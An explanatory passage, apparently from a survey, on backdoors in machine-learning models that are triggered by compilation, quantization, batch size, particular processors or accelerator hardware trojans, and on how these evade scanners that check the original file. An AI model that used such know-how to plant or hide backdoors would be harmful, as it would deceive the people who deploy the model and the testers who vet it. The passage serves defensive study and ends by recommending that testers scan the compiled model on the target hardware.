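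A complete report would still not show whether any of these parts can be trusted. A compromised compiler has a hash like any other program, and a compromised accelerator may sign an accurate description of the software it runs. The report can, however, link a deployed system to a tested one. If a laboratory scans a model on an H200 with a certain compiler, it can sign the result together with the whole configuration, and a user can then check that the server's configuration matches. Without the configuration, a clean result from the laboratory gives a user little evidence about how the model behaves on a server with A100s.

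Some influences change too quickly for such a list to capture. Servers process several requests together, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. Möller and colleagues found that changing the batch size left their backdoors almost fully effective in some cases and disabled them in others. An attacker who controls the operating system can also change the weights in memory after the report. In Clifford and colleagues' comparison, an attack of this kind succeeded on 96% of triggered images.

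### How much access the attacks need

Anyone with an account can upload a model with an ordinary backdoor to Hugging Face. Since few users check signatures or scan what they download, an attacker seems to have little reason to corrupt a compiler, let alone a chip. Clifford and colleagues concede that an attacker who distributes an already compiled model could just as easily distribute another kind of backdoor, but they write that theirs is harder to detect.

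The objection is strongest for accelerator trojans. In the attack Warnecke and colleagues describe, the attacker has to get a circuit into the chip before or during manufacture, and later needs access to the device to copy the model and program the trojan. They consider this realistic for governments and multinational corporations. In HAMLOCK, the attacker has to control the accelerator's design or manufacture and also change the model. Amgain and colleagues acknowledge that such attacks on machine-learning accelerators have not been widely observed outside the laboratory. An attacker who can alter a military customer's chips might still prefer this route, because the customer may train its own models instead of downloading them.

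The objection is much weaker for attacks that rely on honest tools. Chen and colleagues' attacker only has to publish a model and wait for users to compile it, and a backdoor activated by quantization requires no more. To target a particular processor, the attacker must also know or guess which one the victim uses. Loose and colleagues' attacker needs access to a machine of that type, but anyone can rent one for most of the platforms they tested. These attacks require little more than publishing an ordinary backdoored model. They become more attractive as repositories and companies begin to scan the models they receive, because the scanner usually examines the original file on its own hardware. Testers can remove that advantage by scanning the rounded and compiled model on the type of processor that will run it, although they may still have to find a trigger.
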